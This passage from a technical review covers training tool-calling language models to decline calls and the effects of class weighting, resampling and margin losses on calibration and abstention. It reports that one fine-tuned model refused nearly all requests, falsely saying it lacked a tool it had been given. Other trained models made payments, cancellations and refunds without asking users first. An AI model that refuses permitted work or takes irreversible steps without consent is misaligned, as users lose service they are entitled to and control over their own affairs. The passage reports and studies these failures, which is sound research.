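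### Turning tool calls into no-call examples

When a model has tools, a developer can change the input so that declining is correct regardless of what the model knows. Liu and colleagues did this with APIGen, a pipeline that writes requests, runs the matching function calls and discards those that fail. They made 8,000 no-call examples from its output, either by removing tools that the correct answer used or by deleting a required parameter from a tool. The target response became an empty call or a short explanation. The first three rows below follow their example, and the last two show the kinds of changes that later studies made.

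| Request | Tool on offer | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in Palo Alto on 25 December | weather by city and date | call the tool |
| the same | house prices by city | decline |
| the same | weather by city only | decline |
| Weather in Palo Alto on the day I arrive | weather by city and date | ask for the date |
| Weather in Palo Alto on 25 December | air quality by city and date | decline |

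The rows vary widely in difficulty. A model can reject the house-price tool by its topic alone, but to reject the air-quality tool it has to compare purposes, which the models in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* failed to do. Removing tools automatically can also produce wrong labels. Another tool on the list may still handle the request, and if a two-part request loses the tool for only one part, an empty call is too cautious.

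Ross and colleagues built their examples in matched sets. They started from requests with a known correct tool call and had a language model write two variants of each. One left out the value of a required parameter, so the right response is to ask for it. The other was a related question that the tool can't answer. They removed a value only when the tool had at least two required parameters, to avoid empty requests such as "What is the current stock price?" In a manually checked sample, 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were sound. Wrong labels may matter more here than in most training data, where a few percent is tolerable, because a mistaken variant teaches the model to decline a request that it should serve.

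Examples that call for action can also include tools that the model should not use. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) retrieved the 20 tools most similar to each request. They used a language model to remove any that could plausibly have served the request, then kept the closest of the rest as distractors alongside the right tool. Their no-call examples were vague messages such as "How are you?" and requests missing a required detail.

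### What happens as the share grows

The small models in *Hammer* became worse at declining to call a function after fine-tuning on the public APIGen collection of 60,000 examples. To fix this, the Hammer team took 7,500 of those examples, removed the correct function from each list of available functions, and changed the answer to an empty list. They chose the number after an experiment on Qwen2-1.5B in which every training set had 10,000 examples and only the share of no-call examples varied. As the share rose, the model got better at recognizing irrelevant functions and worse at making correct calls. The overall score was highest at a share of about 10%, which the paper offers for reference only, since the best share may change with the model and the data.

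That caution is right, for two reasons that the set-up makes visible. Because the total was fixed, every added no-call example replaced a call example, so the loss in calling may come partly from having fewer calls to learn from. And "overall" depends on how the benchmark weighs the two abilities. If $s$ is the share, $I(s)$ the score for declining, $C(s)$ the score for calling, and $w$ the weight on declining, the best share maximizes

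$$w\,I(s)+(1-w)\,C(s),$$

and at an interior maximum $w\,I'(s)=-(1-w)\,C'(s)$. A benchmark that puts more weight on declining will have its maximum at a larger share. The weight does the job of the abstention cost, except that the benchmark's designers chose it and not the person who deploys the model.

The number of no-call examples also doesn't determine how accurately a model declines or calls. The 7-billion-parameter models from the two projects had almost the same number (8,000 and 7,500), drawn from the same collection. *Hammer* reports that the xLAM model declined correctly on 79.8% of BFCL's irrelevance cases, compared with 72.9% for the Hammer model. On the relevance cases, xLAM called when it should 80.5% of the time and Hammer 92.7%. The relevance figures are rough, since the percentages imply only 41 cases. The models also had different starting points, and Hammer's training replaced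 function names with random strings so that the model would rely on the descriptions. Any of these could account for the gap.

Ross and colleagues found that adding random pairings of tools and unrelated questions to the training data of a 4-billion-parameter model made it better at declining, but also made it call tools too seldom. Adding their whole matched training set had a similar, smaller effect. In supervised fine-tuning, they got the best results with two examples of calling a tool for every example of asking or declining, so a third of the examples had no call.

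They compared this with preference training, in which the model sees a better and a worse response to the same request and learns to make the better one relatively more probable. The matched sets suit this well because they already contain the wrong kinds of response, which can serve as the worse one. The table gives their results for two Nvidia models. F1 measures, out of 100, how well a model chooses the right kind of response, averaged over the kinds.

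| Model and training | When2Call F1 | Correct calls, BFCL | Correct refusals, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, other tool data only | 29.7 | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, with When2Call, supervised | 48.1 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, with When2Call, preferences | 51.0 | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, other tool data only | 31.9 | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, with When2Call, supervised | 49.4 | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, with When2Call, preferences | 52.4 | 62.5% | 78.1% |

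Preference training did better on every measure, and with it the larger model no longer got worse at calling. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Half of the preference data consisted of pairs that ranked a correct call above one with a wrong value or a missing parameter. The supervised models had no such pairs, and the pairs may have kept calling from getting worse.

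### Filtering refusals out and adding declines back

Kovalenko and Redchych changed one group of no-call examples at a time, so their study is the most useful of these for separating the effect of the kind of example from the effect of the number. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a declaration of its effects, so a program can replay a model's calls and check that the model got the user's consent before any step that can't be undone, such as deleting an event or sending an email. They also tested whether what the model learned carries over to a second domain, an online shop with 17 tools that never appear in training.

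Their first training set for Qwen3-4B had 5,976 worked solutions from the office and 15,001 examples from three public collections. The resulting model solved 99.4% of new office tasks, up from 52.6%. On the BFCL prompts that the benchmark's designers wrote (the "non-live" part), its calling accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It made no call on 374 of 400 simple Python prompts, where the original model had called every time. In 255 of those cases, it replied that it had no access to the tool provided in the prompt.

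About 780 examples from one public collection, Nvidia's Nemotron-Agentic, contained stock phrases of this sort. Around 16% of the training set began without a function call, including an office example that answered an arithmetic question in prose. The model apparently learned to refuse requests that asked it to compute something. The office tests didn't reveal the problem because each task either needed a call or was plainly off-topic. The model's score for declining irrelevant functions even rose from 88.8% to 95.8%, but only because it refused nearly everything.

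The researchers then removed 1,751 public examples with refusal templates, capped examples that open without a tool call at 5% of each public collection, and dropped the arithmetic question. Calling recovered to 84.8%, but irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%, well below the original model. The filter had also removed the examples that taught the model to decline properly, and every remaining public example contained a call. The model used an internal rate of return tool when a prompt asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when a prompt asked for compound interest.

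They tried two ways to teach the model to decline again. The first removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so the only right response was to say what was missing. Irrelevance detection stayed at 75.0%, but on prompts contributed by users it fell from 74.4% to 66.4%.

The second used near misses. These were public requests that had a correct call, with the original tools replaced by one to three others on a similar topic. The original Qwen3-4B was given 6,000 of these and declined 3,831. Training used 1,500 of the declined requests, with the model's own replies as targets. Keeping only requests the model declined guards against labels that are wrong because a substitute tool would have worked. Irrelevance detection rose to 89.6%, level with the original model.

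| Training data for Qwen3-4B | BFCL calls correct | BFCL irrelevance | Shop tasks solved | Irreversible steps without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
| unfiltered | 31.4% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 37 |
| filtered | 84.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| filtered, with "tool absent" declines | 87.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
| filtered, with near-miss declines | 86.7% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

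The last column counts the payments, cancellations and refunds that the model made without asking first in 547 shop tasks. This count rose from 24 to 64 when the training data included near-miss declines. Success at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%, and success at purchases fell from 32% to 7%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between tools that fit and tools that don't made the model more decisive about whether to call a tool, but less likely to ask for confirmation before calling it. The new examples didn't show the model proposing an action and waiting for a reply, which is a third option besides calling and declining.

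This result is tentative because each of these data sets had only one training run. In another part of the study, two runs of the same method that differed only in their random seed made 16 and 53 such calls. The collapse in refunds is harder to attribute to chance, but a second run would help confirm it.

The "tool absent" examples helped in a harder version of the office, where a user might ask for a reply to someone who had never written. The filtered model handled 19% of these cases correctly, while the model trained with "tool absent" examples declined 57%. Learning to notice a missing tool seems to have helped it notice a missing email, but it didn't help with a tool that was present and slightly wrong.

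To fix the missing confirmations, the researchers wrote each tool's effects into its description. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask only when it saw particular names. Unconfirmed steps fell only from 24 to 19.

### Training on pairs of good and bad responses

The same study tested whether examples of mistakes could do what the positive examples had not. The researchers collected 7,580 pairs, each with a good and a bad next step for the same conversation. The bad steps included redundant calls, wrong arguments, deletions without consent, and templated refusals when the model should have made a call. Starting from the model trained on filtered data, they compared three objectives. Unlikelihood training adds a loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of the bad step, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token.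 Negative preference optimization also lowers the probability of the bad step, but its effect weakens as that probability falls further below a reference model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the good step relative to that of the bad one. A control model trained for the same number of additional training steps on positive examples alone.

None of the three beat the control on the harder office tasks or in the shop. Shop success fell from 83.7% to between 62.9% and 71.3%, and irrelevance detection fell from 77.5% to between 58.3% and 69.2%. However, DPO made the fewest unconfirmed irreversible steps, 5 compared with the control's 24.

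When the researchers repeated unlikelihood training with only the pairs that put a call above a refusal, irrelevance detection dropped to 36.2%, compared with 74.2% without those pairs. So the pairs mainly changed how readily the model calls, and did not make it better at telling when to call.

An earlier round had failed worse, partly because the loss also suppressed the marker that closes a tool call, which good calls need too. Models trained with two of the three objectives left 29% to 68% of their calls unclosed. The training loss looked excellent throughout, and the fault showed up only when the models ran on held-out tasks.

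These findings seem to contradict Ross and colleagues, who got their best results from preferences. The difference is probably that their pairs include cases where admitting inability is preferred to calling a closely related tool. The EffectWorld pairs penalized calls on requests that needed no tool, but none preferred a decline to a call when the offered tool was a near miss, and the refusal pairs, their largest group, all favored calling. If this is right, preference training is limited by the contrasts in its data, much as supervised training is. Nobody has yet tested this directly by including equal numbers of near-miss declines in the data for both methods.

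### Smaller and weaker models

Kovalenko and Redchych repeated two of the recipes on three other models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters. The filtered data did much more damage to Qwen3-1.7B than to its larger relative. Irrelevance detection fell from 81.2% to 35.4%, and "tool absent" declines brought it back only to 43.8%.

Falcon3-3B started at 34.6%, and training on filtered data hardly changed that. Training on examples of "tool absent" declines raised it to 37.9%, but in the shop the model's calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01 and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%. It had learned to do almost nothing with unfamiliar tools. Phi-4-mini, trained on the same examples, lost 29 points on ordinary office tasks.

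Phi-4-mini also shows how a refusal score can mislead. Before training, it scored 100% on irrelevance because it wrote its calls in a format BFCL couldn't read, and BFCL counts any reply without a readable call as a correct refusal. When the researchers read its replies more leniently, the score was 87.5%.

After training on filtered data, all three models also took more irreversible steps in the shop without confirmation. The original versions took one or two each, and the trained versions took 45, 6 and 39. The original counts may be low partly because those versions solved only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks. The researchers tried near-miss declines only on Qwen3-4B, so it isn't known whether a weaker model could learn from them, or whether its own replies would be reliable enough to use as training targets.

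### Why there is no universal ratio

The EffectWorld data allow a rough comparison between two training sets with similar shares of no-call examples. In the unfiltered set, about 16% of the examples opened without a call, and the model refused almost everything. Filtering reduced that share to 7.3%, and adding 1,500 near-miss declines raised it to at most 14.5%. The model trained with those declines called correctly on 86.7% of the non-live prompts. The share alone can't explain such different outcomes, which probably depend on what the no-call examples had in common with one another and how they differed from the calls.

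The two sets of decline examples differed in more than the cue. There were about 600 "tool absent" examples, if each altered task appeared in both of the study's formats, against 1,500 near misses. The "tool absent" examples came from the simulated office, while the near misses came from varied public requests, and the "tool absent" targets weren't in the model's own words. Near-miss training may also have restored a skill that Qwen3-4B already had, since it used only cases that the original model declined. The cue is still the most likely explanation, because the "tool absent" examples had no effect on non-live irrelevance prompts and worsened results on the user-written ones. An experiment with equal numbers of both kinds from the same source would settle the question.

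Greenstein and colleagues provide further evidence that models learn an easy cue from few examples but don't transfer it well to other data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on about 1,800 examples each from their own data, APIGen and ToolACE, another synthetic collection. The untuned model declined on 1.3% of BFCL's irrelevance cases, and the tuned models declined on 93% to 97%. On the no-call cases in one another's data, the tuned models scored between 28% and 69%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the BFCL figures, because a language model graded the replies against a reference and some cases called for a question rather than a refusal. Even so, a model that had learned a general rule for abstaining probably wouldn't drop so far.

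Because of those starting points, the best share of no-call examples for one model may also be wrong for another. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool almost every time and had to learn to decline from scratch. Qwen3-4B already declined well, so its developer mainly needed to preserve that ability. The 10% in *Hammer* and the third in *When2Call* come from different models, kinds of no-call example and measures of success, so they don't contradict each other, and averaging them would be meaningless.

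To find the right share of no-call examples for a particular model, a developer should keep the number of call examples fixed while adding no-call ones, which the Hammer experiment did not do. Otherwise a drop in calling could come from either too many no-call examples or too few call examples. If good no-call examples are scarce, class weights can stand in for some of the missing ones, but they add no new cues.

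## Reweighting and resampling, and what they do to confidence

Resampling has much the same effect as a class weight because it changes how many examples of each class the model trains on. Oversampling repeats examples from rare classes, and undersampling discards examples from common ones. Either way, the model learns the probabilities of the altered data, which are wrong for the inputs it receives in use. A selector that applies Chow's threshold to these probabilities will make bad decisions about when to abstain, unless the developer corrects for the altered class balance or chose it with those decisions in mind.

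### Weighting a label and weighting the decision

Developers may weight a rare label, such as a disease in a screening test, so that the model doesn't neglect it, and leave abstention to a separate selector. When a model learns from examples marked "act" or "withhold", they may instead weight the withhold decision.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Take all the inputs for which the true probability of the weighted class is $p$, and let $q$ be the probability that the model reports for them. With weight $w$, the average cross-entropy loss on these inputs is

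$$-w\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

It is lowest where $wp/q=(1-p)/(1-q)$, which gives

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{q}{1-q}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds by $w$, so it adds $\log w$ to the log-odds. With several classes, each reported probability is proportional to $w_y p_y$.

Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease and the developer gives them a weight of 19, so that the two classes count equally. For a patient whose true probability is 0.20, the model outputs 3.8/4.6, or 0.83. If every error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2, the confidence threshold is 0.8, and the system diagnoses a disease that four out of five such patients don't have. Dividing the model's odds of 4.75 by 19 undoes the weighting and gives odds of 0.25, which is a probability of 0.20.

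| True probability of disease | Reported probability | Decision from the reported value | Decision from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | no disease | no disease |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | refer | no disease |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | refer | no disease |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | disease | no disease or refer (equal cost) |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | disease | refer |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | disease | disease |

The system should refer patients whose true probability lies between 0.20 and 0.80. With the weight left in, it refers those between about 0.013 and 0.17, so it refers none of the patients it should.

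Fixing the coverage doesn't avoid the problem, although it only requires the confidence scores to be in the right order. The weight keeps patients in order of risk, but a selector ranks them by confidence in the predicted label, and that order changes. At a true probability of 0.05, "no disease" is right 95% of the time, but its confidence is only 0.50. At 0.20, the system predicts "disease" with a confidence of 0.83 and is right 20% of the time. The selector would withhold the first answer before the second. A weight can therefore leave the AUROC unchanged and still make the risk-coverage curve worse.

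A weight on the withhold decision can be useful as it is, because it changes the threshold for withholding. Let $u$ be the probability that the model's answer would be wrong. If the withhold examples have weight $w$ and the model takes whichever decision it finds more probable, it withholds when $wu>1-u$, or $u>1/(1+w)$. Chow's rule withholds when $u>c$, where $c$ is the cost of abstaining. The two agree if $w=(1-c)/c$, which is 4 when $c=0.2$. This equivalence between weights and thresholds is a basic result in cost-sensitive learning, the study of problems with unequal error costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Charles Elkan, 2001) treats it in general form.

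Developers can easily choose the wrong weight or account for the abstention penalty twice. A developer with 95 act examples for every 5 withhold examples may choose a weight of 19 simply to balance them. The model then withholds whenever $u$ exceeds 0.05, as if the penalty for abstaining were only 0.05. A developer who chooses the right weight of 4 may also require a reported probability of 0.8 before the model acts. Because the weight and the threshold both account for the same penalty, the model then acts only when it would be right more than 94% of the time.

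Language model training can introduce such a weight by accident. Some training code averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over examples. Each token of a 10-token refusal then counts five times as much as each token of a 50-token tool call. This includes the first token, which often determines whether the model calls a tool.

### Correcting for changed class frequencies

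Undoing a weight is a special case of a more general correction. If a class makes up a share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ of the training data and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ of the inputs in use, the corrected odds are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}.$$

Tool-using models need this correction more often than medical ones, because the developer decides how many no-call examples to include. Suppose a third of the training examples need no tool, but only 5% of real requests do. The correction multiplies the odds of no call by (1/19)/(1/2), or about 0.105, so a predicted no-call probability of 0.60 becomes 0.14.

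*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction of this type for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUROC.

The correction assumes that only the class proportions change between training and use, and that the inputs within each class look the same. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, where a few training examples may not represent the inputs the model later receives. The assumption is also doubtful for no-call examples, because the models Greenstein and colleagues tuned did badly on no-call cases from one another's data.

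### The damage to calibration in practice

Medical statisticians have tested these methods on risk models, where doctors may act on the probability itself. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated patients with a rare outcome. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling, or SMOTE, which creates synthetic rare examples by interpolating between real ones.

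The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the model overestimates the risk. If balancing has the same effect as a weight, the intercept should be close to $-\log w$, where $w$ is the number of common examples per rare one.

| Patients with the outcome | $-\log w$ | Median intercept after balancing |
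|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never improved the median AUROC. Refitting the intercept corrected the average predicted risk in nearly every scenario. The exception was an unpenalized model with 24 predictors, trained after undersampling on about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it.

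The same thing happened with real data on ovarian tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant. The formula gives an intercept of −1.44, and the balanced models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic regression detected 31% of the malignant tumours, while the balanced models detected around 70%. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as balancing and left its probabilities usable.

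The formula might fit logistic regression unusually well because the model is simple. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the exercise with six methods, including support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees. Models trained on the original data had equal or better calibration on average in every scenario. As before, refitting the intercept corrected the average risk, but not the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. Oversampling and SMOTE often lowered the slope, probably because the models overfitted the repeated or synthetic examples, and dividing the odds by $w$ can't correct the slope.

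However, balancing improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients when only 2% had the outcome. Random forests trained on oversampled data also stayed well calibrated in the simulation where 20% had the outcome, though not on real intensive-care records.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the tests to ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients. They balanced the classes one to one and compared several kinds of model, including an ordinary neural network and TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. Oversampling and SMOTE slightly lowered the AUROC overall, and undersampling made no significant difference. The typical Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Some of their calibration intercepts appear below, next to the value the formula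 gives.

| Model and task | $-\log w$ | Original data | Oversampled | Undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Gradient boosting, death in intensive care | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 |
| TabPFN, raised ketones | −1.29 | 0.07 | 0.61 | −1.31 |

Undersampling shifted all four models by about the expected amount. Oversampling did the same for the first two, but shifted the gradient-boosting model by less than a third of that amount and made TabPFN underestimate the risk. Dividing TabPFN's odds by 3.6 to undo the oversampling would have made the underestimate worse. A developer should therefore measure the shift on held-out data rather than assume it equals $\log w$.

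Training on the original data didn't guarantee good calibration either. Before any balancing, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar had a calibration intercept of −2.73 and a slope of 0.11. The study didn't test class weights or milder balancing ratios. Both of its neural networks used tabular data, so balancing could harm calibration by a different amount in networks for images or text.

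### When a network fits all its training data

These departures may arise partly because the formula describes a model that can't fit every training example separately. If some inputs have the disease and similar ones don't, such a model gives them a probability in between, and the weight shifts it. But a large network can fit each example separately. For an example it has memorized, $p$ is in effect 0 or 1, so $wp/(wp+1-p)$ is also 0 or 1, whatever the weight.

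Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images were classified as dogs, but by the end this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

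The mathematics of the loss suggests why. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the amount by which the score of the right label exceeds that of its closest rival. Once $m$ is large, the loss on the example is roughly $e^{-m}$, and a weight turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 19 is thus equivalent to 2.94 units of margin. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making all its scores larger, and 2.94 units matter a lot when the margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 100. For linear models, training provably ends up with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, which depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

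L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, limits how much the margins grow. It restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Batch normalization also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton couldn't fully explain why. This is awkward for a developer, because the effect of a weight of 19 depends on the regularization and on when training stops.

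Weights probably still matter in ordinary fine-tuning. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the most strongly weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained how the effect of weights fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), in theory, weights still matter when the number of training steps is limited, because they affect the margins and the balance between the training data and the target population.

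But when Byrd and Lipton undersampled one class, the network assigned more test images to the other, and weighting the loss didn't cancel this out. Unlike weighting, removing examples changes which ones lie near the boundary.

Their experiments recorded the networks' predicted labels but not their confidence. A weight might therefore still distort confidence after it has stopped changing the predictions, which is another reason to measure the shift.

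### Margin losses and logit adjustment

If weights fade because they don't change the final margins, one remedy is to ask for different margins directly. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, proposed a loss called LDAM that does this. With $z_j$ as the network's score for label $j$ and $n_j$ as the number of training examples with that label, the loss is

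$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}\exp\big(z_k-(z_y-\Delta_y)\big)\Big), \qquad \Delta_y=C\,n_y^{-1/4}.$$

The correct label's score must be the highest even after subtracting $\Delta_y$, which is larger for rare labels. The fourth root comes from a bound on the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. For two classes with margins $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the main part of the bound is proportional to $1/(\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1})+1/(\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2})$. Moving the boundary widens one margin and narrows the other, and the sum is smallest when each margin is proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. With 19 common examples for each rare one, the rare class gets about twice the margin of the common class.

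This makes the model overconfident about both labels, because the deduction is applied during training but not when the model is used. Suppose the deductions are 1 for the rare label and 0.48 for the common one, and the model minimizes the loss exactly. When a label is correct 80% of the time, the model reports a confidence of 0.90 if it is the rare label and 0.84 if it is the common one. Multiplying the odds by a single factor can't correct both errors, so the developer has to recalibrate on held-out data.

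Cao and colleagues also found that weights work better late in training. They trained without weights first, then lowered the learning rate and switched the weights on. In their experiments, weighting or resampling from the start produced worse internal features than ordinary training. The effect of balanced sampling may also depend on the data. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that balanced sampling helps a network learn good features when the examples' content is closely related to their labels, and that uniform sampling is better otherwise.

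Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects the scores by the class frequencies. It comes in two versions, both of which *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) restates. If $f_y$ is the score for label $y$, $\pi_y$ the label's share of the training data and $\tau$ the strength of the adjustment, the first version trains normally and then picks the label with the largest

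$$f_y-\tau\log\pi_y.$$

The second applies the adjustment during training, computing the cross-entropy loss on the softmax of $f_y+\tau\log\pi_y$, and then picks the label using $f_y$ alone.

With $\tau=1$, both versions estimate the probabilities that would hold if all labels were equally common. This suits a developer who wants a low balanced error, but it affects confidence in the same way as a weight of 19 on a 5% class, again turning a true probability of 0.20 into 0.83. The advantage is that the ordinary probabilities are easy to recover. They are the softmax of $f_y$ after normal training and of $f_y+\log\pi_y$ after adjusted training. A system can use the adjusted scores to choose a label and the ordinary probabilities to decide whether to release it.

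The first version works properly only if the network is already calibrated on the training distribution, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out. A related problem is that a network's predictions may imply class frequencies that differ from those in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the implied frequencies by averaging the network's predictions, then uses them to correct the predictions. On two image collections with many rare classes, the correction raised the scores of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

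Fixed deductions and offsets can also fade as a network's scores grow, for the same reason that weights do. LDAM guards against this by normalizing the last layer, which limits the size of the scores. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, divide the score by a margin parameter instead, so the adjustment grows with the scores. For two classes and a score $h$ that is positive when the model favours the positive class, an example with label $y=\pm1$ has the loss

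$$\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{y\,h}{\rho_y}\right)\right),$$

where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the margins for the two classes. They prove that minimizing this loss leads to the lowest ordinary error rate, and that minimizing a class-weighted loss in general does not. The weight-to-probability formula shows how that failure arises. With a weight of 19, a model that picks the more probable label chooses the rare one whenever its true probability exceeds 0.05, while the ordinary error rate is lowest with a cut at 0.5. Undoing the weight removes this particular problem.

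Cortes and colleagues note that their margins conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, whose method, LDAM, gives the rare class the larger margin. For a fixed total margin and inputs of similar size, the margin-dependent term in the Cortes bound is smallest when each class's margin is proportional to the cube root of its number of examples. At a ratio of 19 to 1, this makes the common class's margin about 2.7 times the rare class's. Cao and colleagues bound the balanced error, which counts each class equally, whereas Cortes and colleagues bound the ordinary error rate, which counts each example equally and so gives the common class more weight.

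Training with the clipped loss does not make the score a probability. In practice, Cortes and colleagues train with smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss. With margins in the ratio of 2.7 to 1, a flexible model that minimizes the logistic version gives the rare class a positive score when that class's true probability exceeds about 0.27. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the scores before applying Chow's rule.

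### Choosing what to do

1. Start with the data as they are. Train on them, then check calibration on held-out inputs that have the mix of classes expected in use. If the model ranks inputs well but makes the wrong decisions, move the threshold. Andersen and colleagues recommend this order for clinical models, and it costs little to try elsewhere. If the training mix is artificial, as it is with most no-call examples, correct the odds for the change in frequencies first.

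2. Add weights or resample if the model hasn't learned the rare class by the end of an affordable training run, as can happen when common examples dominate the early steps. Undersampling also makes sense when the common class is too large to train on in full. It had the most predictable effect on calibration in the clinical tests, but it throws information away.

3. After weighting or resampling, estimate the shift in the log-odds on held-out data with the natural class mix, and subtract it. If the slope is also wrong, fit that too. Then check the error rate separately for answers that name the rare class and for those that name the common one, since an average over both can hide large errors on the rare class. If the weight was on the withhold decision and already expresses the abstention cost, leave it in and don't add a second threshold.

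4. Collect more examples if the model still can't tell the rare cases from the common ones at any threshold. In a data set of 2,500 patients with a 1% outcome, about 25 have it. A weight of 99 makes those 25 count as much as all the others, but the model still has only 25 cases to learn from, along with whatever happens to be peculiar about them. A cheap test is to retrain with half of the rare examples. If the results on held-out data get clearly worse, more examples will probably improve them, and they should come from the situations in which the model fails.

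## Loss functions that include the option to abstain

Weighting and resampling change how much each example counts, but the model still learns only to answer, and a threshold applied after training determines which answers are withheld. Several research groups have instead put abstention into the loss, so that the network learns which inputs to abstain on. Any such loss has to beat the simple baseline of training a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and withholding the answers with the lowest softmax response. This baseline adds almost no computation, and it is hard to beat unless something in training has made its confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

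### How label smoothing spoils the baseline

Label smoothing is one common way to spoil it. An ordinary training target gives the right label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Label smoothing takes a share $\varepsilon$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels. With ten labels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the right label's target becomes 0.91 and each other label's becomes 0.01. Label smoothing often improves accuracy a little, and developers of image classifiers use it so routinely that some papers don't mention it.

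Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch and varied only $\varepsilon$. They used ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and Cityscapes (street scenes in which the network labels every pixel). The smoothed networks had a slightly lower error rate at high coverage, but quickly became worse than the plain ones as coverage fell. With selective risk capped at 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had to abstain on nearly every image.

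This is odd at first sight. Smoothing shrinks all the targets by the same rule, so a network that fitted them perfectly would keep its answers in the same order of confidence. But networks fit some inputs better than others. Xia and colleagues show that, compared with plain cross-entropy, smoothing adds a downward push on the predicted label's score of

$$\varepsilon\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right),$$

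where $p$ is the true probability that the prediction is right. Suppose two ImageNet predictions have the same confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 50%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the push is 0.095 on the first and 0.050 on the second, so training lowers the network's confidence most where the confidence was deserved.

The damage was greater on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects and looked at the 10% of images (about 9,100) on which each network was most confident. The plain network got 168 of them wrong, and the network with $\varepsilon=0.3$ got 905. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

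A correction after training recovers much of the lost performance. It subtracts the average from the network's raw scores, divides them by their overall size (a $p$-norm, with $p$ chosen on validation data), and uses the largest result as the confidence. This works because a smoothed network tends to have higher raw scores on its wrong answers than on right answers with the same softmax response, and the division lowers the confidence of those wrong answers. The correction did little for networks trained with plain cross-entropy, which lack this pattern. A special loss may therefore beat a smoothed baseline only because smoothing weakened the baseline.

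### Training a selector alongside the predictor

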